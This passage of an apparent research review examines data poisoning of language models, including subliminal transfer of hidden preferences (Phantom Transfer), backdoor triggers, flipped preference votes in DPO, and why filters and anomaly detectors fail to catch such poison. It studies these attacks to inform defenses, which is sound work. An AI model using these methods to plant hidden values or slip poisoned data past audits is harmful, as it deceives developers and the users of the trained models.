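Here $s$ is a system prompt, the vector $\psi(s)$ represents it, and the vector $\varphi(x,y)$ represents a request $x$ and its answer $y$. If the vectors for many training samples have a small component in the direction of the vector for the prompt "You love owls", training on those samples changes the model much as the prompt would.

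On this account, a biased teacher doesn't have to write the data, because a selection of existing samples can have the same bias. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used Aden-Ali and colleagues' method to select subsets of a real preference dataset that made models sycophantic or misaligned. The effects also appeared in models other than the one used for the selection. Explanations that depend on one model's weights don't predict this transfer.

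Hu and colleagues also found the trait in numbers that hadn't changed the student's preferences. Their method, SALVE, searches for a prompt that would explain a dataset, and for these numbers it recovered prompts naming the teacher's preferred animal. The preference did transfer when they changed how the student trained, for instance by updating only the vectors that represent its input tokens. So a developer who trains one student and sees no effect can't conclude that the data are clean.

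### The narrow conditions for number-based transfer

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile side effect of *LoRA*, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains a small addition to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are narrow, $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition, and the rank $r$ limits how complicated the addition can be. In the wolf experiment, the student named the wolf 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The best rank varied by animal, and the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained. Blank and colleagues also found no effect in three models trained this way.

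Whether the preference appears depends just as much on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student named the wolf 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% of the time under Qwen's default prompt. A developer could suppress the preference by changing the prompt, but could also miss it by testing with a prompt that doesn't bring it out.

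*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations also use tens of thousands of samples. Phantom Transfer, the attack behind the Reagan example at the start, worked even when developers paraphrased the data or trained a different model from the one that wrote them, though the other demonstrations might suggest that either precaution is enough.

### Phantom Transfer

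Besides the Reagan answers, Draganov and colleagues collected and filtered everyday answers from two teacher models, Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1, that had been given a hidden preference for Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They trained four student models from three developers on the data for each target. On average, the students named the target in 51% of answers after training on Gemma-3's data, 37% after training on GPT-4.1's, and at most 0.25% after training on clean answers.

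The students also learned more than to say Stalin's name. GPT-4.1 chose him as its least favorite leader 36% of the time after training on clean answers, but never after training on pro-Stalin answers written by Gemma-3. The attack's strength varied with both the model that wrote the data and the target. Pro-Stalin data written by GPT-4.1 barely worked on any student. In a separate test with 30 public figures, the largest student's rate of naming the target rose by 54 percentage points for Neil Armstrong and not at all for Pablo Picasso.

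A preference can pass from Gemma-3 to GPT-4.1, so accidents of a single model's weights can't explain the transfer. Draganov and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect by steering the teacher with a vector, and they left even the most obvious answers in the data. When asked why someone might visit a zoo, the steered teacher mentioned "the intricate beauty of God's creation". Yet students trained on this data named Catholicism or a related faith in at most 26% of answers, and usually in fewer than 20%. The researchers suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and subjects from their pretraining data. The preference also transferred better through answers to open-ended requests, where the teacher has more freedom in its wording. The researchers haven't identified the features that carry the preference.

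They tested eleven ways of treating the data before training, including a baseline that deleted a random tenth of the samples. In the table, "informed" means the defender knew about the attack. The informed word filter compared the suspect data with the same teacher's clean answers to the same requests. The informed judge was a language model given the target, the method and examples of suspicious content. The last four columns give the share of about fifty questions on which GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on Gemma-3's answers.

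| Defense | Poisoned samples removed | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Random deletion | 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency | 4.1–5.1% | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.3–5.4% | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge | 0.1–1.2% | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, informed | 1.4–5.8% | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
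| Paraphrasing every answer | 0% | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | Not reported | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | Not reported | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | Not reported | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest | Not reported | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | Not reported | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by first estimating what the clean samples look like, using statistics that a minority of outliers can't distort much. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags samples that end up alone after few splits.

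Deleting a random tenth of the data changed the result for the UK by ten points, so differences of that size between defenses mean little. Paraphrasing weakened the attack more than any other defense except the classifier. Averaged over four students and four targets, the success rate was 56% after random deletion, 48% after the informed judge and 36% after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing removed about a third of the effect, but it destroys the signal in the number experiments.

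The informed judge found traces of the preferences. It removed "Tea. Rain.", given as two examples of liquids, from the pro-UK data, and "Forge Ahead.", a slogan for a clothing brand, from the pro-Stalin data. The preferences still transferred without such hints, so the hints don't fully explain the transfer. The uninformed judge removed random passwords and the first digits of a credit card number from the pro-Catholic data.

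Both kinds of filter can work. As the table at the start showed, they removed every sample of the older "BadMagick" backdoor. The informed versions also removed every poisoned sample from a dataset that gives a model the persona of Adolf Hitler. In a third dataset, about Israeli dishes, the informed judge caught every poisoned sample and the word filter caught none.

Draganov and colleagues also rebuilt two attacks in which harmless-looking answers follow a secret code. In one, a flower's name stands for the answer to a multiple-choice question. A stronger judge, which had the codebook, removed all 1,035 coded samples for each attack and kept all 1,035 clean ones. The judge could check samples against a description of the poison, but nobody has such a description for Phantom Transfer.

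### Was the test fair?

In the experiments behind the table, the biased teacher wrote every sample. Several defenses assume that most of the data are clean, so the researchers tested them under conditions they weren't designed for.

When every sample is poisoned, spectral signatures have no added variance to detect, because the earlier formula for the variance, $1+e(1-e)d^2$, equals 1 for any shift $d$ when the poison fraction $e$ is 1. Activation clustering still produces two clusters, but both are entirely poisoned. SPECTRE estimates the poisoned samples instead of clean ones, and the samples that an isolation forest flags are no more poisoned than the others.

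Even a good filter would look bad in this test. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the poisoned samples and 2% of the clean ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 samples are poisoned, it leaves 100 poisoned and 8,820 clean samples, which lowers the poisoned fraction from 10% to 1.1%. But all 52,000 samples in this test are poisoned, so the filter would leave 5,200 samples and the fraction would stay at 100%.

The fraction of poisoned samples largely determined how well the attack worked. In a separate experiment with Gemma-3 as the student, Draganov and colleagues mixed pro-Catholic answers with clean ones. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples had the same effect as one with 4,000 and 6,000. When the set consisted entirely of 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, the student named Catholicism in more than half of its answers. The 5,200 samples in the example might therefore be enough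 for a successful attack. When a dataset is wholly poisoned, the attack's success rate after filtering is a poor measure of how well a filter recognizes poison, and the share of samples the filter removes is a better one.

Draganov and colleagues don't report that share for the four methods that use representations. Their appendices give the prompts, thresholds or training settings for the other defenses, but not the number of clusters, the cutoff or the number of samples removed for these four. According to the main text, the representations came from a general-purpose sentence model. Tran and colleagues and Chen and colleagues took theirs from a network trained on the suspect data, because training separates the poisoned samples from the clean ones. Draganov and colleagues also didn't test the four methods on "BadMagick" or the other control datasets, so the methods may have failed because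 of how the researchers set them up.

The test was fairer to the word filters and judges, which compare each sample with outside data or a description and so don't need a clean majority. A perfect filter or judge would have deleted every sample. But the uninformed word filter barely distinguished poisoned samples from clean ones for any of the four targets.

The classifier had the greatest advantage, because it learned from labeled examples of clean data and of all four kinds of poison. According to the appendix, it chose the correct class out of five 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. (The main text gives about 30%, and a smaller training set.) It recognized the pro-Stalin answers best, and the pro-Stalin attack was the only one it stopped. It let through 4,266 of the pro-UK answers, and after training on those, GPT-4.1 Mini named the UK 36% of the time.

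A developer who buys a dataset from one contractor, or trains on the answers of one compromised model, may have a dataset that is wholly poisoned. Methods that need a clean majority then offer no protection. The table doesn't show whether the same methods could find a poisoned minority when a developer combines many sources.

The closest test used a dataset of 50,000 samples, half of them poisoned, to make models favor Catholicism when the request mentioned Reagan. The effect survived the informed judge and paraphrasing, and questioning the trained models didn't reliably expose it. But the poisoned samples weren't a minority of the dataset, and the researchers don't report how the representation methods performed on it.

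They also didn't try measuring the harm that data do, as RONI does. Judging by their own figures, this might have caught some of these datasets. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma-3's clean answers and between 23% and 36% after training on its poisoned ones. But a defender would need the clean answers for comparison, and the attack doesn't depend on the drop. When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, it scored 77% after clean training. After poisoned training, it scored between 71% and 81% and named Catholicism, Reagan and the UK at least 90% of the time.

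## Why tests of single samples find little and tests of the whole set can find more

Draganov and colleagues tested filters on the Phantom Transfer data. The filters used many samples to set the criteria for suspicion, but then kept or removed each answer based on its own content. Most did little better than random deletion. Poor filter design could explain this, but there is also a statistical reason. If each poisoned sample differs only slightly from clean ones, any test of single samples will make many mistakes. But training combines thousands of samples, and many slight differences in the same direction can add up to a large change in the model.

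### A limit on any single-sample test

A *single-sample test* judges each training sample separately. Suppose that clean samples come from a distribution $P$ and poisoned samples from a distribution $Q$. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set $A$ of possible samples:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A\,\lvert Q(A)-P(A)\rvert$$

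For example, the set might contain all answers longer than ten words. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no sample could come from both.

The samples that a test flags also form a set. The probability that a poisoned sample falls into it is the test's true positive rate, and the probability that a clean sample does is its false positive rate. So for every single-sample test,

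$$\text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

This is a standard result in statistics. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses it to bound how well privacy attacks can do, and Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies it to software for detecting AI-written essays.

Suppose some feature of clean answers has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and poisoned answers have an average of 0.1 and the same spread. If both follow a normal distribution, the distance is

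$$2\,\Phi(0.1/2)-1\approx 0.04$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. No single-sample test of this feature can beat random deletion by more than 4 percentage points. The best test removes every answer above 0.05, halfway between the two averages, which catches 52% of the poisoned answers and 48% of the clean ones. A defender who is willing to lose only 5% of the clean answers has to draw the line at 1.64 and catches 6% of the poisoned ones. The poisoned answers that get through still average 0.08 more than clean answers that have passed the same filter, so about four-fifths of the shift survives.

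Variety in the clean data makes this harder. Garland imagines a university where 10% of students write very much like AI, at a distance of 0.05 from AI text. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least 75% of those students' essays, or 7.5% of all honest essays. A dataset from many contributors will probably include a few who honestly write much as the attacker does, and a filter that removes most of the poison must remove most of their work too.

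### How faint signals add up

Suppose a contractor supplies 5,000 answers, which are either all poisoned or all clean. A *whole-set test* can use their average, which varies much less than a single answer. The average's standard deviation, called the standard error, is $1/\sqrt{5000}$, or about 0.014. A poisoned average of 0.1 is about 7 standard errors from the clean average, and only about one in a trillion clean batches would be that far off by chance.

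*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives a version of this argument that doesn't depend on normal distributions. The defender takes the set $A$ on which the two distributions differ most and counts how many samples fall into it. In the example, $A$ contains the answers above 0.05, so a clean batch should have about 2,400 of them and a poisoned batch about 2,600. If the defender draws the line at 2,500, the probability of misjudging either kind of batch is at most

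$$e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $\delta$ is the total variation distance. With 5,000 samples and a distance of 0.04, this is about 2%. If the distance were half as large, the defender would need four times as many samples for the same guarantee.

Small effects can add up during training by the same arithmetic. Suppose each answer pushes the model toward some preference by an average of 0.1 if it is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. After 5,000 answers, the pushes add up to about 500 if the answers are poisoned and 0 if they are clean, give or take 71. Real training is less tidy because a sample's effect depends on what the model has already learned. But in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, the faint useful part of each update added up in roughly this way.

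The example assumes that every poisoned answer carries a little of the signal. The average shift could still be 0.1 if one answer in a hundred were shifted by 10 standard deviations and the rest not at all. A single-sample test would easily find those 50 answers, and removing them would end the attack. In Phantom Transfer, removing the answers with recognizable hints didn't stop the preferences from transferring. This suggests that the signal was more widely spread, although some answers may have carried strong signals that the judges couldn't recognize.

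A whole-set test can detect that a batch contains poison without identifying the poisoned answers. If half of the 5,000 answers are poisoned, the average is still 3.5 standard errors too high, which should make the defender suspicious. But if the samples are independent, the rest of the batch doesn't help the defender judge any particular answer, so the 4-point limit still applies to picking out the poisoned half. The defender has to reject the whole batch or find out who supplied which answers.

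Dilution weakens the test quickly. If a fraction $e$ of the samples is poisoned, and each poisoned sample is shifted by $d$ standard deviations, the average moves by

$$e\,d\,\sqrt{n}$$

standard errors. When only 1% of the 5,000 answers are poisoned, this is 0.01 × 0.1 × 70.7, or about 0.07 standard errors, and ordinary random variation hides it completely. To get back to 7 standard errors, the defender would need 50 million answers with the same share of poison.

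### The need for reference data and a direction

In the example, the defender knows the clean average exactly. In practice, the defender has to estimate it from reference data, which adds random error. With 5,000 reference answers, the difference of 0.1 is 5 standard errors instead of 7, and with 500 it is 2.1.

The reference data also have to be clean. *SAGE* (2026) reviews a defense called De-Pois, which by default treats 20% of the training data as trusted. Its accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks toward 0.5%. But according to *SAGE*, assuming that the trusted data are clean is a bigger problem than needing so much of them. If a fifth of the reference answers came from the same attacker, the difference in the example would shrink from 0.1 to 0.08, and if the attacker supplied both datasets, it would disappear.

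Harmless differences can cause false alarms. Reference answers written by a different model, or for slightly different requests, could easily differ from the suspect answers by 0.1 standard deviations, and the test would give the same 7 standard errors. A very large dataset therefore lets the defender detect tiny differences, but most of them may have nothing to do with poisoning.

Finally, the defender has to know which feature to measure. Suppose there are 4,096 independent features, and the poison could shift any one of them or any combination. The defender can add up the squared deviations of all the averages, each measured in standard errors. For clean data, the total is about 4,096, give or take 91. A shift of 7 standard errors adds about 50, so the defender would probably miss it. Checking a list of specific directions works much better. Even among a million chance results, the largest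 is rarely above 6 standard errors, so a real shift of 7 in a listed direction would usually stand out. A defender who can list the politicians, companies and ideologies an attacker might favor, and measure a feature for each, is therefore much more likely to detect the poison than one who searches for any change at all.

Testing only one direction can fail even when much of the data is poisoned. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 150 samples, about half of them poisoned. The defender knew the clean distribution exactly and compared the data with it along one fixed direction. The attacker knew the direction and moved the poisoned samples so that their values along it looked normal. The poison still changed the classifier's decision boundary, but the test gave a p-value of 0.24,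 meaning clean data would look at least this unusual about a quarter of the time.

### Filters that measured the wrong feature

The total variation bound is one reason filters fail. Another is that poisoned samples sometimes differ a good deal from clean ones, but not in the feature the filter measures.

Koh and colleagues designed attacks on linear classifiers to get past all five anomaly filters described earlier. The attacker added poisoned samples equal to 3% of the clean data, and each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class. The error rate still rose from 3% to 24% on a dataset of Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on a set of film reviews. The nearest-neighbor filter missed poisoned samples that were close together, because each had near neighbors. The filters based on class averages were harder to evade, but they still allowed samples within a certain distance of the average,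 so the attacker kept the poisoned samples within that distance.

The attacker had unusual advantages, since it knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Even so, one of the attacks had no appreciable effect on a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. The training-loss filter greatly reduced the damage when the defender used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected, or trained less thoroughly. A person might also have noticed the poisoned emails, because the attacker only had to produce word counts, which needn't correspond to grammatical text. And a defender with a trustworthy test set would notice an error rate of 24%. The experiment is still relevant to attacks on values because it contradicts the assumption behind anomaly filters that samples must look unusual to have a large effect.

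*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) tested a filter on an attack closer to a change of values. The poisoned samples taught a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen subject, such as men or the Democratic Party, and to answer other questions normally. The filter, proposed earlier by Wan and colleagues, removes the samples with the highest training loss, on the theory that a model learns its proper task faster than it learns the poison. The test used Llama-7B, a small language model, and 10,000 training samples, of which 1% were poisoned. Removing the half with the highest loss eliminated 48% of the poison.

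Random deletion would have removed about 50 of the 100 poisoned samples, give or take 5, so the filter did no better than chance. It also removed half the clean data. The poison could do serious harm at this concentration. In another test with 1% poison, a medical chatbot refused 23% of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, but rarely refused the same questions from others.

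Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the poisoned samples had no unusual loss because the model had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so "I'm sorry, but I can't" was an easy answer to learn. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to give either refusals or unfamiliar answers to the same 100 prompts, and the refusals required smaller changes to its parameters. The same explanation may apply to data that another chatbot wrote, since fluent, conventional answers are also easy to predict. Searching for refusals instead of unusual loss would have found the poisoned samples, and a reviewer could then have asked why the model should refuse questions about the Democratic Party. Al Mamun and colleagues recommend checking refusals by hand, though they consider this impractical for large datasets.

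*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three anomaly detectors for text, and a language model that judged the quality of each sample, on poison that was meant to make a model reveal private training data. The anomaly detectors examined the requests, the answers, or both together. Most of these configurations found no poison at all. The best one had an F1 score of 0.378. (F1 combines the share of the poison that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.)

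A single-sample test can still catch every poisoned sample if they differ enough from clean ones in the feature it measures. *Winter Soldier* (2025), a study of poison in pretraining data, made no attempt to disguise its poisoned samples, and an ordinary quality classifier rated all of them as low quality.

The failure of particular filters doesn't prove that the difference is small. Garland explains that a classifier with accuracy $a$ on an equal mix of two kinds of text gives only a lower limit on the distance between them:

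$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\ge 2a-1$$

If a classifier is right 60% of the time, the distance is at least 0.2. If it is right half the time, the distance is at least 0, which is always true. A better classifier might raise either bound. None of the experiments above measured the distance itself, so they don't establish how close a value-shifting attack can keep its samples to clean ones.

### Triggers that look like natural features

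Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a defender cannot avoid these failures by looking for every suspicious feature, because a backdoor trigger is just another feature.

In one experiment, researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos. The labels were still correct and the pictures reasonably realistic, but a classifier trained on them became more likely to label any picture with a hat as a cat. Tennis balls have a similar effect in the original dataset, which nobody had tampered with. Pasting one onto a picture of something else can make a classifier label it "tennis ball". An attacker could use either the hat or the tennis ball to control the classifier's answers, and nothing in the data shows that someone planted only the hat.

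This problem is at least as serious for values. Any large collection of text has political leanings, recurring examples and conventions of politeness. Removing every such pattern would remove much of the ordinary data, so a filter needs some way to tell the planted patterns from the natural ones.

Pichler and colleagues consider a defender who knows the clean distribution exactly but nothing about the attacker. They prove that if the number of possible samples is infinite, for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing. This is true even if the clean and poisoned distributions hardly overlap.

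Suppose clean answers are drawn at random from an enormous list of possible answers, and the attacker draws only from a secret 0.1% of that list. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.999, so a defender who knew the secret could recognize almost every poisoned sample. But a defender who doesn't know it sees a few thousand different answers, all of them on the list, and has no reason to suspect anything. If the list were short, the attacker's answers would begin to repeat, which would expose the attack.

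Pichler and colleagues calculated how many training samples a defender would need to keep the chance of error at 10% against every possible attack, when the number of possible samples is finite. The number has more than 3,600 digits for images in the CIFAR-10 format, while the lower limit for a small table of flower measurements is only about ten. These are worst cases, and they stress that detectors can work in specific situations. They conclude that a detector's designers have to assume something about the attacker or the data, and should expect an attacker to know those assumptions.

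### Better learned features

The example with a shift of 0.1 considers only one feature, and a better detector could combine several. If 100 independent features each had a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the best combination would have a shift of 0.1 × √100, or 1 standard deviation. The limit on a single-sample test would rise from 4 percentage points to 38. The samples might also differ much more in some feature that nobody has thought to measure.

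Better features can help a defender only up to the limit set by the distance between the complete samples, because any feature of a single sample is calculated from that sample and can't reveal a difference that the complete samples don't contain. Koh and colleagues are skeptical of better outlier detectors for another reason. They write that, for many common distributions, even a perfect model of what clean samples look like can't stop an attacker from substantially skewing a dataset's statistics.

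A detector that compares samples can find poison that tests of single samples miss, because poisoned samples often resemble one another. Spectral signatures, for example, look for a direction in which a whole group of samples has shifted. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a small set of poisoned samples must have enough combined influence to change the model. It examines pairs of images and texts, each of which may look plausible on its own. It checks whether images with similar texts also look alike, whether the same phrases keep recurring, and whether removing a phrase makes a text fit better with those of similar images. Across 19 attack configurations, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison, along with 5.4% of the clean data.

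This is strong evidence that better features can defeat some attacks whose samples look harmless. But those attacks taught a model a specific false association between images and text, which tends to leave repeated phrases or mismatched neighbors. An attack that teaches a general preference might not leave either. TraceGuard also failed against some attackers who knew how it worked, and it removed data from datasets that contained no poison.

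Khaddaj and colleagues took a different approach, which assumes that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model. They trained 100,000 image classifiers on random parts of CIFAR-10 to estimate how much each training image affected the model's output on the others. They looked for groups of images that strongly reinforced each other and removed the images that appeared in these groups most often. In all eight tests, adding the trigger to images lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on the remaining data by less than one percentage point. In the first test, accuracy on images with the trigger was 20% without a defense, 31% after filtering with spectral signatures and 85% with the new method.

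Even there, the trigger didn't always appear to be a strong feature. In one test, half of the poisoned images were enough to install the backdoor fully, so adding more had no measurable effect. The researchers had to train on smaller parts of the data to see the trigger's effect. Training anything like 100,000 copies of a language model would be far too expensive. A preference for one politician also may not be the strongest feature in a set of chatbot answers, since their length, language and tone probably affect the model more.

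### More knowledge of the attack

Knowing more about the attack helps a defender approach the limit, but not exceed it. Pichler and colleagues compare defenders with increasing amounts of information, up to one who knows both the clean and the poisoned distribution. When the defender thinks poisoned and clean datasets are equally likely, even this one has a chance of error of at least

$$\frac12-\frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

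where $N$ is the number of samples and $\gamma$ is the poison fraction. Suppose a reviewer reads ten answers from a dataset that may be 10% poisoned, and the distance is 0.04. The reviewer will be wrong at least 48% of the time, however much they know about the attack. With thousands of samples, the formula no longer guarantees a high error rate, and a knowledgeable defender may do very well.

Knowing the distribution helps a defender much more than having a description of the attack. In Phantom Transfer, the judge that was given a description removed little of the poison, while the classifier trained on labeled examples stopped the pro-Stalin attack. So at least for that target, poisoned and clean answers differed enough for a single-sample test to be useful.

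Defenders rarely have such examples before an attack. *SAGE* notes that investigations of past incidents produce confirmed examples of both poisoned and clean data, and that existing defenses use only half of them. These examples help most when attackers repeat themselves. Koh and colleagues warn that future poison may not look like past poison, so a classifier that recognizes pro-Stalin answers might help little against an attacker with a different target.

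## Value data have no correct labels to check against

If someone labels a photo of a cat "dog", almost anyone who sees the photo can correct the label, and comparing the photo with similar ones also exposes the mistake. In preference training, the label records which of two answers a rater preferred, and honest raters often disagree. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that people usually label an image the same way but would finish a sentence about vaccines or the greatest tennis player differently. An attacker can therefore submit a label that many honest people would also have chosen.

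Raters also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets in which the same person rated nearly identical items on a 100-point scale. In one, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. In the other, where people rated how harmful requests were, 29% of the ratings for reworded versions of the same request differed by more than 15 points. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A check that compares each rating with those of similar items would raise many false alarms on such data, even without an attack.

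Some comparisons have a correct label, for example when one of the two answers gets a sum wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings are probably reliable in such cases, but are more concerned about judgments of harm, political neutrality and other values.

Removing inconsistent raters to clean up the data would make a model stricter even if there had been no attack. In the harm dataset, the more consistent half of the raters judged content to be 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Developers can't easily screen out inconsistent raters when hiring, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

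### How a vote changes the model

Developers turn votes into training in two main ways. The older method first trains a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score $r$. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. If a rater preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for the request $x$, the loss for that vote is

$$L=-\ln\sigma(z),\qquad z=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

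Here $\sigma(z)$ is the predicted probability of the vote. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimization), then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, skips the reward model. It uses the same loss but calculates the score from the language model itself:

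$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The numerator is the answer's probability under the model in training, and the denominator is its probability under the original model. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the original.

Flipping a vote swaps the two answers, which changes the sign of the score difference $z$. Suppose $z$ = 2, so the model predicts that 88% of raters will prefer the first answer. A vote for that answer has a loss of 0.13 and a slope of −0.12 with respect to $z$, so training on it raises $z$ slightly. If an attacker flips the vote, the loss is 2.13 and the slope is +0.88. The flip raises the slope by exactly 1 for any value of $z$.

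A filter that removes high-loss samples might well catch the flipped vote. But if the model's estimate is right, 12% of honest raters prefer the second answer, and their votes have the same loss of 2.13.

When many people vote on the same pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted share matches the actual share $p$, which happens at a score difference of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 75% of honest raters prefer the first answer, the difference is 1.10. If an attacker flips enough votes to reduce that share to 65%, the difference falls to 0.62. The model still scores the first answer higher, but by a smaller margin, and each vote looks like an ordinary opinion.

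### Experiments with poisoned preferences

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained with DPO. For *content injection*, they altered 3% of the preference pairs so that the model would mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration more often. For *alignment deterioration*, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of the pairs to make the model's answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. Both attacks were backdoors triggered by a short stock phrase at the end of the request.

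Averaged over the four targets, content injection raised the rate of mentions by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost exactly like clean ones. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Alignment deterioration lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points, as scored by a separate reward model, but honesty by at most 12.

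Fu and colleagues also varied the poison fraction $e$ for three of the models and found that the logarithm of the rate of mentions, $f$, rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the line was

$$\ln f = 143.37\,e-7.41$$

The researchers' line gives a rate of 0.06% without poison, 0.25% with 1% poison and 4.5% with 3%, so each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the rate by about 4.2. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. The line doesn't support this for very small amounts, because 0.1% poison would raise the rate only from 0.06% to 0.07%. It also can't hold beyond about 5% poison, where the predicted rate exceeds 100%.

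One test tied unhelpful answers to requests dated 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for earlier years and 27 for 2024 and 2025. It was also low for 2026 and 2027 (28 and 32), although neither year appeared in the training data. A defender who compiled a list of suspicious dates from the data would have missed 2026 and 2027.

They also tried rDPO, a version of DPO designed to cope with noisy labels. On one model, it reduced the average effect of alignment deterioration only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. Another training method, IPO, which they think overfits less, reduced it to 22.7.

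These attacks differ from an always-active attack that shifts values. A model that mentions Tesla more often doesn't necessarily favor Tesla, and the trigger makes the behavior easier to teach. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, measured how much a trigger helps. They flipped votes in a dataset of 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness to make the trained model give harmful answers on many subjects. Earlier work had needed to poison about 4% of the data when training with PPO, but 0.5% (about 212 pairs) was enough with DPO.

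That result required a trigger and carefully chosen pairs, and to choose them the attacker first had to train a model on the clean data. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama 2 7B reached 3.4 when the attacker poisoned a chosen 0.5% of the pairs, and 2.3 when the same number were picked at random. The best pairs for attacking Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for the other two models. Without a trigger, the attacker had to flip about 25% of the votes, or 50% if the pairs were random. The 25% figure is more relevant to a shift that is always active, although making a model prefer a single politician might take fewer flipped votes than making it generally harmful.

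Pathmanathan and colleagues then tried to find the poison with several of the classic defenses. When 5% of the data was poisoned, spectral signatures did not separate poisoned pairs from clean ones. Clustering by gradient produced a few mostly poisoned clusters, but each contained only one to five pairs. Removing the 10% of the data with the highest loss missed most of the poison. Removing the pairs with the *lowest* loss caught 60% of the poison when the poisoned pairs had been carefully chosen, perhaps because the model had learned those pairs especially well, but it failed when they had been chosen at random.

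None of these methods examined the votes themselves. In this dataset, a reader could probably have noticed many of the flipped votes, because the "preferred" answer was the more harmful one. If both answers had been acceptable, reading them would have revealed much less.

### Newer results on flipped votes

Two papers from 2026 update this picture. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derive a minimum number of flips for attacks on DPO. They study *log-linear* models, a simplified class in which the log-probability of an answer depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. To make training end at a particular model, an attacker must flip at least

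$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

votes, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the model the attacker wants. That gradient is a sum over all the pairs, so the minimum generally rises with the size of the dataset. They also cite a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds new pairs needs a number proportional to the original dataset. The figure of 212 pairs therefore shouldn't be read as a fixed number that would work on a dataset of any size.

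The other paper offers a defense. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, limit the damage from flipped votes without trying to find them. In a log-linear model, a flip changes the gradient by an amount whose size is

$$s=\beta\,\lVert\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)\rVert$$

where $\psi$ lists the features of an answer. Swapping the answers doesn't change $s$, so the defender can calculate it without knowing which answer should have won. The defender then removes the $K$ pairs with the largest values, where $K$ is the most flips the attacker could have made. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

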